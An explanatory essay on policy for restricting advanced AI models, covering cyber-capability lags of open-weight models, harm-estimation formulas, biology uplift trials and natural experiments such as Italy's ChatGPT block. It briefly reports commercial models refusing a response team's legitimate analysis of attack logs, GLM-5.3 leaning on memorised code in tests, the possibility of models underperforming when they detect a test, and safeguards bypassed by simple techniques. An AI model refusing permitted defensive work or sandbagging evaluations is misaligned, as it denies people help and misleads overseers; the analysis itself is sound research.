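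When opportunistic misuse is very low, safeguards have little to deter and minimally restricted weights do best. As misuse rises, the best policy becomes safeguarded weights, then the defender-first window, and finally controlled access if adversaries are also slow to find substitutes. Controlled access is best at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grow, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest adversaries and the fastest. How quickly China will catch up may therefore matter less to the choice of policy than how much good open models do.

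These shares are not probabilities. Safeguarded weights win in 43.6% of the combinations Commey tried, but nobody has shown that those combinations are equally likely or that the real world lies among them. When Commey widened the ranges of the inputs, the share of combinations in which controlled access wins rose from 7.7% with the narrowest ranges to 32.3% with the widest, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. The rise came from the choice of ranges, because the widest ones include cases with much more opportunistic misuse and cases in which open access brings no extra benefit, and both favour control.

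Commey ranks the policies by their everyday benefits, with minimally restricted weights first and controlled access last. The simulations vary the size of these differences but never the order, which Commey calls the most consequential structural assumption. The reach of defenders is also fixed, at 0.18 under controlled access and 1.00 under open release. A laboratory that gave hosted access to every hospital and software maintainer who asked for it would reach many more defenders than 0.18 implies, but the simulations never test that policy. The baseline favors controlled access when it assigns an irreversible loss to open weights and none to controlled access, although a hosted service can also fail badly, for instance if someone breaks into it. The 2,048 combinations do vary this assumption.

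The assumption that acquisition times are independent is harder to accept, because the publication of a strong open-weight model gives adversaries and defenders a substitute at the same time. A constant rate also poorly describes the wait for such a model. At Commey's baseline, adversaries have about an 8% chance of finding a substitute in the first month and the same chance in each later month until they find one. In practice, the chance is probably low at first, unless someone steals the weights, and jumps when a rival developer publishes a model.

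### How far open models lag behind

The obvious source of real rates is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It measured each day's lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

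Epoch's estimate of the lag depends on how it defined "significantly". It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples it drew to represent the uncertainty in the scores. If it had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. By that stricter test, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, had caught up with GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but not with Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Epoch adds that both estimates of the lag may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models.

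Cyberattacks are closer to what the June directive was about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models from the first nine months of 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

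The upper figure comes from tests in which a model must attack a simulated company network from start to finish. On one network, where the attack takes 32 steps and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders. It also found the open models cheaper to run, with a long attack attempt costing about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, although DeepSeek's model was less capable on these networks.

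The next version, GLM-5.3, came out in August and gave researchers several more readings:

- Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it had announced in April. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that test the lag was about four months.
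- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's index of cyber capability in October. Epoch AI had built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which also test exploit construction.
- The security company Irregular ran 13 multistage attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That is about eight months before GLM-5.3.

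The lag for a single model ranges from four to eight months, depending on the test. Barry's figure is higher than AISI's lower one, but the two used different tests, so the difference doesn't mean that the gap widened between July and October.

All these lags measure the age of closed models that open ones have already matched, but a government that restricts today's best model needs to know when another model will match it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports, for example, that on another general index GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result could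 not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### From a benchmark lag to a working substitute

In a June newsletter, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. There was little evidence for this at the time, because AISI had found GLM-5.2 comparable only to models from February or earlier. GLM-5.3's exploit scores have since made the claim more plausible. But Uren also assumes that an open model that matches a closed one on a benchmark gives everyone who wanted the closed one what they need.

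Converted directly into a rate, a lag of four to seven months would be 1.7 to 3.0 a year, two to three times Commey's baseline for adversaries. Defenders would have the same rate, since anyone can download the weights, so adversaries would lose their advantage. Commey declines to make this conversion and leaves both rates open. A particular person may get a working substitute sooner or later than the lag suggests, for reasons that differ between the groups.

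A model's release date is often earlier than the date when people can use it. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, it offered hosted access at once but published the weights eleven days later, and it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run them. GLM-5.3 was at first available only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. People who rent a hosted copy instead of using their own computers can have one much sooner, but they have to send data to another company.

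A benchmark score may also overstate how well the substitute works. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code it had memorised to help find them in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker who targets a bank's private software cannot rely on the model having memorised the code. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so the comparison between open and closed models may still be fair even if both scores are too high.

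Sophisticated adversaries may not have to wait for an open release. They can steal a restricted model's weights, buy accounts through intermediaries, or train their own model on its outputs. If any of these works, their delay is shorter than the wait for an open release, possibly much shorter. Researchers have little chance of measuring this delay, because an adversary that has stolen a model will want to hide the theft.

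Opportunistic misusers depend more on how easy a model is to abuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, and report that the same attacks failed against its safeguarded models. In Commey's baseline, default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. The bypass rates don't refute that figure, because they cover only people who try a bypass, while the figure also depends on how many never try, which nobody has measured.

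Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also delay defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's response team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The models refused, apparently because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so other defenders may not find a substitute as quickly. Commey notes that nobody has compared matched teams with and without such a fallback, so the case shows that refusals can delay defenders but not how long the delay typically lasts.

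Papadatos of the organisation SaferAI, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders also need a substitute they are allowed to use, and an employer or regulator may forbid a Chinese model even if its weights are free. Some people ignore such rules. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools, and people in Italy used technical workarounds when their regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023. These users get access sooner than the rules allow, but a hospital's security team can hardly base its defences on a tool it has to hide.

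The delay also depends on where an organisation is located. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer the processors that AI models need. Elsewhere, an organisation that loses access to a foreign hosted model has to find another foreign host or run a smaller model on ordinary servers. Gomes expects restrictions to push demand towards informal channels and providers with less oversight, but much of the evidence concerns smuggled chips and workplace bans, so it gives more support to the general mechanism than to any estimate for AI models.

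Finally, attackers and defenders both have more work to do after they get access to a model. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to test a fix, send it out and wait for people to install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in the browser's code, but users had not yet received the update. Even if attackers and defenders download such a model on the same day, the attackers can be ready first. Commey tested this possibility by adding separate delays between the release of the weights and their effective use. At the baseline, publishing safeguarded weights at once beat the defender-first window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

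## Estimating the harm that access would add

How much a delay is worth depends on what attackers would have done with the time. Commey's model takes that harm as an input, and nobody has measured it directly. An analyst can build an estimate from four smaller quantities: how many attacks people attempt in a year, what share of the attackers would use the AI system, how far it would raise their chance of success (the uplift), and how much damage each success does. The added harm is the product:

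attempts × share using the AI × rise in success rate × damage per success.

Suppose that criminals attempt 10,000 frauds a year, that 20% of them would use a new model, that it would raise their success rate from 5% to 8%, and that a successful fraud costs the victim $50,000. (These numbers are invented.) The model then adds

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $3 million

of harm a year. That covers only people who would have attempted fraud anyway. If the model also tempts newcomers into 1,000 further attempts, and 8% of those succeed, they add another $4 million. So the newcomers can matter more than the uplift to existing criminals, and they are harder to count, because before the release they haven't done anything.

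### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, work through a chain of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview. They want to translate the safety thresholds of different AI companies into one unit, dollars of expected harm per year. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and calculate for each

q × N₀ × P × H.

N₀ is the number of attempts per year without AI, and q is the additional attempts that AI causes, as a fraction of N₀. P is the chance that an additional attempt succeeds, and H is the damage per success. For ransomware against large companies, N₀ is 50,000 and q is 0.10, which makes 5,000 additional attempts a year. If P is 60% and H is $4 million, those attempts cause $12 billion in damage a year.

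| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Added harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | 19.20 |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | 7.20 |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | 15.00 |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | 8.25 |
| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | 12.00 |
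| Data theft, large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | 6.00 |
| Four most sophisticated kinds | | | | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | | **67.90** |

The total of $67.9 billion is for a model that anyone can use through an API. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the first four rows, which are ordinary high-volume crime. The model's measured hacking ability affects only the two rows for large companies, where the 60% is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network. The total is $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 20% of attempts, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes it. If attackers already have a model of that weakest kind, the marginal risk of Mythos Preview is $18 billion, and a developer that claimed to avert $67.9 billion by withholding it would be overstating the harm averted almost fourfold.

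The formula also leaves out attackers who were already active and could use the model too, because it counts only additional attempts. For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues put the existing success rate at 50%. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts also rose to 60%, that would add $20 billion to the $12 billion in the table. Doing the same for the first six rows, with the same inputs, brings the total to about $164 billion. The general equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows for this effect, but the dollar figures don't include it.

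Anterola and colleagues set defenders' use of AI to zero, an omission that raises their estimate. They think defensive AI is most mature against ordinary crime, where most of the estimated harm lies. If it cancelled half of the harm in the first four rows, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled three quarters, to $30.7 billion. The $67.9 billion therefore covers only harm and doesn't subtract the benefits of the same model.

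### Where the numbers come from

The best-supported input is the total cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year. For this figure, Anterola and colleagues cite Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who give a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, which shows how much a count of reported losses can miss. Anterola and colleagues then chose numbers of attempts, success rates and damages for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. Ordinary crime's large share of that total results from their choice and is not a separate finding.

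They tested how the added harm changes with the total cost of cybercrime and with the way a developer releases the model. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Who can use the model | Cybercrime costs 100 | Cybercrime costs 500 | Cybercrime costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through an API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
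| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's staff only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these amounts with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's law on catastrophic AI risk. Public access exceeds it in every column and vetted access in none. (The law refers to damage from a single incident, while the table adds up a year of mostly small ones, so the comparison is loose.)

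Each column shows how the estimated harm changes with the restriction on access. In the middle column, vetting users instead of letting everyone in reduces the harm from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, or by more than 99%. But this result depends on multipliers that Anterola and colleagues assumed. Open weights double the harm from public access, while vetting leaves between 0.1% of the harm from public access (for the least skilled attackers) and 9% (for the most capable states). They have no measurements to support these values and describe them as targets for an audit to check. The multipliers also don't account for rejected attackers who switch to another company's model.

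Reading across a row is less informative because every entry grows in proportion to the total cost of cybercrime. The table varies that cost and the release method but holds q, P and the relative weights of the ten kinds of attack fixed.

### How errors multiply

In a product of four factors, errors compound. If each factor may be three times too high or three times too low, the result may be off by

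3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

in either direction. The $3 million in the fraud example could then really be $37,000 or $243 million. A restriction that costs honest users $10 million a year would be a bad bargain at one end of that range and an excellent one at the other.

The extremes require all four errors to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others. Suppose each factor has a 95% chance of lying within a factor of 3 of its estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are also independent, their combined spread on that scale grows with the square root of the number of factors, so having four factors doubles the spread rather than quadrupling it. The 95% range for the product is then a factor of 3² = 9 either way, or $330,000 to $27 million in the example.

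The uncertainties are probably not independent, though. A model that makes attacks more successful will probably also attract more attackers, so someone who underestimates one effect will underestimate the other. An analyst who is generally alarmed about AI may also choose high values throughout. The realistic range is somewhere between 9-fold and 81-fold. Dividing $67.9 billion by 9 gives $7.5 billion, well above the $1 billion reference, but dividing it by 81 gives $0.84 billion, just below it. Anterola and colleagues publish single values and leave combining the uncertainties to later work.

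A factor of 3 is not a pessimistic assumption, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contains two estimates, differing by a factor of 7, of how often an attack on a large company's network succeeds from start to finish. One is the 60% from the simulated network. The other is 8.4%, calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, from first entry to final damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference as an open problem. With the lower value, the two rows for large companies would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion. The 60% is itself uncertain because it comes from 10 attempts, which give an exact 95% interval of 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation of the same model counted 3 successes in 10.

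Anterola and colleagues don't give a total for biological attacks. Researchers can improve an estimate for cybercrime by checking it against breach reports and victim surveys. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no yearly number of attempts, no observed success rate, and only hypothetical casualties. The success rate is the only term in the chain that they can study by experiment, by having volunteers attempt stand-in tasks with and without AI.

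### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models before anyone knew who would be in which group.

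Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that the main outcome would be completion of three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but when Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had enrolled, none of those differences was statistically significant either.

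The trial cannot show that the AI models made no difference, because only nine people finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8% and the AI would have seemed to help. The confidence interval includes both a model that cuts success by three quarters and one that multiplies it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, at which 153 participants would have been plenty. At the rate they observed in the control group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

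Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the earlier interval ends at the same number by coincidence). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. But they chose the pooled analysis after the trial, when they knew that completions were scarce, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. The pooled estimate is a reasonable best guess, but it is weaker evidence than a result on the registered outcome would have been.

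Even so, the upper limit is useful because it makes it hard to claim, as someone could have before the trial, that the AI models of mid-2025 make novices ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks.

The comparison group had web search and no AI, so the trial estimates what AI as a whole adds, not the marginal risk of one more model for people who already have last year's models. The participants also received their materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they could work only during fixed sessions for eight weeks, and a determined attacker can take longer.

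### Newer models and more skilled users

The models in the trial were soon out of date. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing and releasing a model. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. This would work for hosted models, because a company can tighten their safeguards if a trial turns out badly, but not for open-weight models.

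Some evidence suggests that newer models would do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with a planning step on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks show that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

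If all 60 had started from a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who planned correctly in 2025 may have been more able, and some of those who planned badly would have failed at the bench anyway. The reanalysis is a reason to expect a larger effect from a trial with newer models, but it doesn't show how much larger.

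The other recent evidence comes from tests done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and on some tasks outperformed experts. According to a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The gap between that figure and 1.42 may be due to newer models or to the tasks, since a chatbot helps more with answering biology questions than with hands-on work. If the tasks are the reason, a safety test that uses only written questions would exaggerate how much a model helps a novice in practice.

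A result for novices may not hold for experts, whose uplift could be larger or smaller. Experts need less help, which leaves less room for uplift, but they can also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which many of the novices could not. Anthropic has run its own uplift trials, which Anterola and colleagues class as expert trials. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the level of 2 that the company had set as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance, and a model that detects a test may also perform below its ability. According to METR's post, trials with expert teams are likely to be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research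 is difficult to define.

Even among novices, the trial measured what people achieved with AI in practice, not the most they could have achieved. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People may get better at using AI even if the models stay the same, so the same experiment could produce different results a year later.

### From a success rate to an outbreak

Even a precise uplift figure would be only one factor in the estimate. The others, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and how much damage they would do, remain a matter of judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected such judgements from 77 people: 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

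Before respondents knew the result of the Hong trial, their median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. Respondents also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, with a median of 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

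Parry and colleagues then asked what the respondents would think if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus roughly double the perceived risk. One likely reason is that novices with AI account for only part of that risk, since the question also covered other sources, such as accidental leaks and people who already have the skills.

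An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people amounts to 400 expected deaths in a single year. Nobody can check this number against experience. In the first survey, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The estimates moved closer together after the respondents saw the trial result and one another's forecasts, perhaps because they had learned something or because people tend to drift towards the group.

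### What quiet years can rule out

Someone who distrusts both formulas and forecasters may prefer to look at the record. If advanced models have been available for three years without a catastrophe, the risk seems to be low, and we can calculate how low.

Let p be the probability of a disaster in any one period, and suppose that the periods are independent and equally risky. The probability of n quiet periods in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

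(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 quiet periods, the upper bound is about 3% per period. For a short record, p is better treated as a rate, the average number of events per period. The same calculation then gives 3/n without the approximation. Three quiet years are therefore compatible with a rate of about one disaster a year. Counting in months doesn't change this, because 36 quiet months give a bound of 3/36 a month, which is also one a year.

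The bound would fall to the forecasting survey's 0.3% only after about 1,000 years without such an outbreak, so no government will ever have a long enough record to tell whether the annual chance is 0.3% or 0.7%. The bound also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2023 could not. Years without an outbreak when models were weaker are therefore little evidence about the risk in the next year.

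The bound also applies to safety tests. In Anterola and colleagues' table of results on the simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 in all 15, and the table gives both a success probability below 5%. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and fifteen with up to 18%. The bound falls below 5% only after 59 consecutive failures. Opus 4.6 may well have been worse at the task than GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and completed more steps on average, but there were too few complete attacks to establish the difference.

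Three years without a disaster give only an upper bound on the rate of disasters, because they are compatible with an average of one a year and also with none in a million years.

### Disasters that a restriction may have prevented

An absence of attacks is even harder to interpret when a restriction is in force. Imagine two countries that both restrict a model. In the first, a group would have used the model to carry out an attack, but could not get it and gave up. In the second, nobody ever had such a plan. Neither country suffers an attack, although the restriction saved lives only in the first. Because the absence of an attack is equally likely in both cases, that outcome alone gives an observer no reason to favour either explanation.

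The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose a restriction stops a share e of the attacks that would otherwise happen, at a rate of r a year. The attacks that still get through happen at a rate of r(1 − e), and n quiet years limit that rate to 3/n. The rate without the restriction could therefore be as high as

r = 3 / (n(1 − e)).

If the restriction is 90% effective, three years without an attack are compatible with ten attacks a year if access were unrestricted. If it is 99% effective, they are compatible with a hundred a year, and if it is perfect, there is no upper limit. The more effective an official believes a restriction to be, the less they can learn from a quiet record about whether it was needed. The same problem applies to critics who infer from the lack of attacks that the restriction was pointless and to supporters who infer that it worked.

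Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from earlier in the chain. Police may find plans, or a provider may notice that someone repeatedly asks for help with a weapon. Unlike a record without attacks, this is evidence that somebody wanted to attack. It doesn't show that the person would have succeeded with the model or failed without it, so it helps estimate the number of attempts and the share using AI, but not the rest of the chain.

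### Misuse that nobody records

Evidence of this kind is much easier to collect for hosted models, because the provider can examine what people ask. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they ask.

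The number of recorded incidents is the number of actual incidents multiplied by the chance that someone notices and reports each one. In an invented example, people misuse a hosted model 100 times in a year, and the provider detects and reports 60% of the cases. People misuse an open model 500 times, and outsiders detect and report 2%. The public record contains 60 incidents for the hosted model and 10 for the open one. People misused the open model five times as often, but a reader who relied on the record would conclude that the hosted model was six times as dangerous.

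The recorded cases also differ in kind. A provider can catch people while they are still asking questions, before they do any harm. Misuse of a downloaded model usually comes to light only if it has consequences, and even then investigators may not find out which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. The records therefore consist largely of attempts for models accessed through a provider and of completed attacks for downloaded models. This also weakens an argument that Kapoor and colleagues relied on in 2024. They knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for vulnerabilities with an open model, but such cases could have occurred without outsiders hearing of them.

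Changes in recorded misuse over time are also hard to interpret. If a provider improves its monitoring, recorded misuse rises while actual misuse stays the same. If it bans an account and the user downloads an open model instead, recorded misuse falls, but the harm may continue where the provider can't see it. An analyst who treated that fall as harm prevented could overestimate the ban's effect. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and a company may want to show that it is vigilant or avoid alarming its customers.

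Counting victims avoids part of the problem, because a company that has lost its data knows it, whatever tool the attacker used. The $500 billion estimate for cybercrime draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States for this reason. Annual surveys of this kind could show whether total harm rises after a powerful model becomes available. But victims rarely know how the attacker worked, so researchers couldn't tell from the surveys how much of a rise was due to that model, its competitors or something unrelated to AI.

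## What sudden losses of access have shown

When a sudden block cuts off some people's access to a model but not others', researchers can sometimes isolate that model's effect, which they can't do with victim surveys. They call the block a natural experiment if the reason for it is unrelated to the outcome they study. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 both fit this description reasonably well. Researchers have used them mainly to estimate lost benefits, because software developers, unlike criminals, leave public records of their work.

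### Two groups and two periods

Suppose one country blocks an AI model and its neighbour doesn't. The table gives invented figures for how many tasks an average software developer finishes in a month.

| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the block | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Neighbour | 60 | 58 | −2 |

Someone who looked only at the first country would blame the block for four lost tasks. But developers in the neighbouring country also finished two fewer, perhaps because the month had fewer working days. Someone who compared the two countries during the block would find a gap of 12 tasks, most of which was already there. Difference-in-differences avoids both mistakes by comparing the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group:

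(46 − 50) − (58 − 60) = −2.

The calculation assumes that without the block, developers in the first country would also have finished two fewer tasks, for a total of 48. This parallel-trends assumption allows the groups to start at different levels, but requires that without the block, their output would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this for the month of the block, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. They can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a period or an outcome that the block could not have affected. The result should be near zero.

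A public holiday in only one of the countries would break the assumption. The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in tasks or percentages. The neighbour's output fell by two tasks, or 3.3%. If the first country's output would have fallen by the same percentage without the block, it would have been 48.3 tasks, and the block reduced it by 2.3 tasks instead of 2.

The method also requires a comparison group that the block doesn't affect. If developers in the two countries work on joint projects, delays in one country can slow work in the other. Suppose the neighbour's developers would have finished 59 tasks without the block. Then the background change was only −1, and developers in the first country would have finished 49. The block therefore reduced output by three tasks per developer in the first country and by one in the neighbouring country, but the formula still gives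 −2. Effects on people outside the treated group are called spillovers, and this one makes the block's effect look smaller than it was.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the order came without warning and concerned privacy, so its timing was unrelated to how well Italian businesses were doing.

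The best-known result was published while the block was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 8,200 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that the Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

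"Output" here means releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of publishing a release was about 2.4%, and the block lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian group included about 960 such users, so over two days the fall amounts to about 23 fewer cases of a user publishing a release. Given the standard error, the data are consistent with a relative fall of anywhere from about 9% to 91%. Broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users without a listed organisation.

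Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost the time looking for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100. Over the week, the number of people using Tor bridges, which hide a connection from censors, was about 9% higher than expected. If they are right, the 50% figure reflects the time spent getting around a block more than the value of ChatGPT.

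Their second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first and reached a different conclusion. It added Spain, enlarged the sample to over 36,000 users, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They now measured whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Among less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later), the chance of doing so rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%, a relative increase of 8 to 9%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users showed no systematic change overall, although they closed somewhat fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests for improvements).

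Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices did more without ChatGPT because it had been giving them wrong answers that they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. Their data cannot separate the two explanations because GitHub does not record who was using a chatbot.

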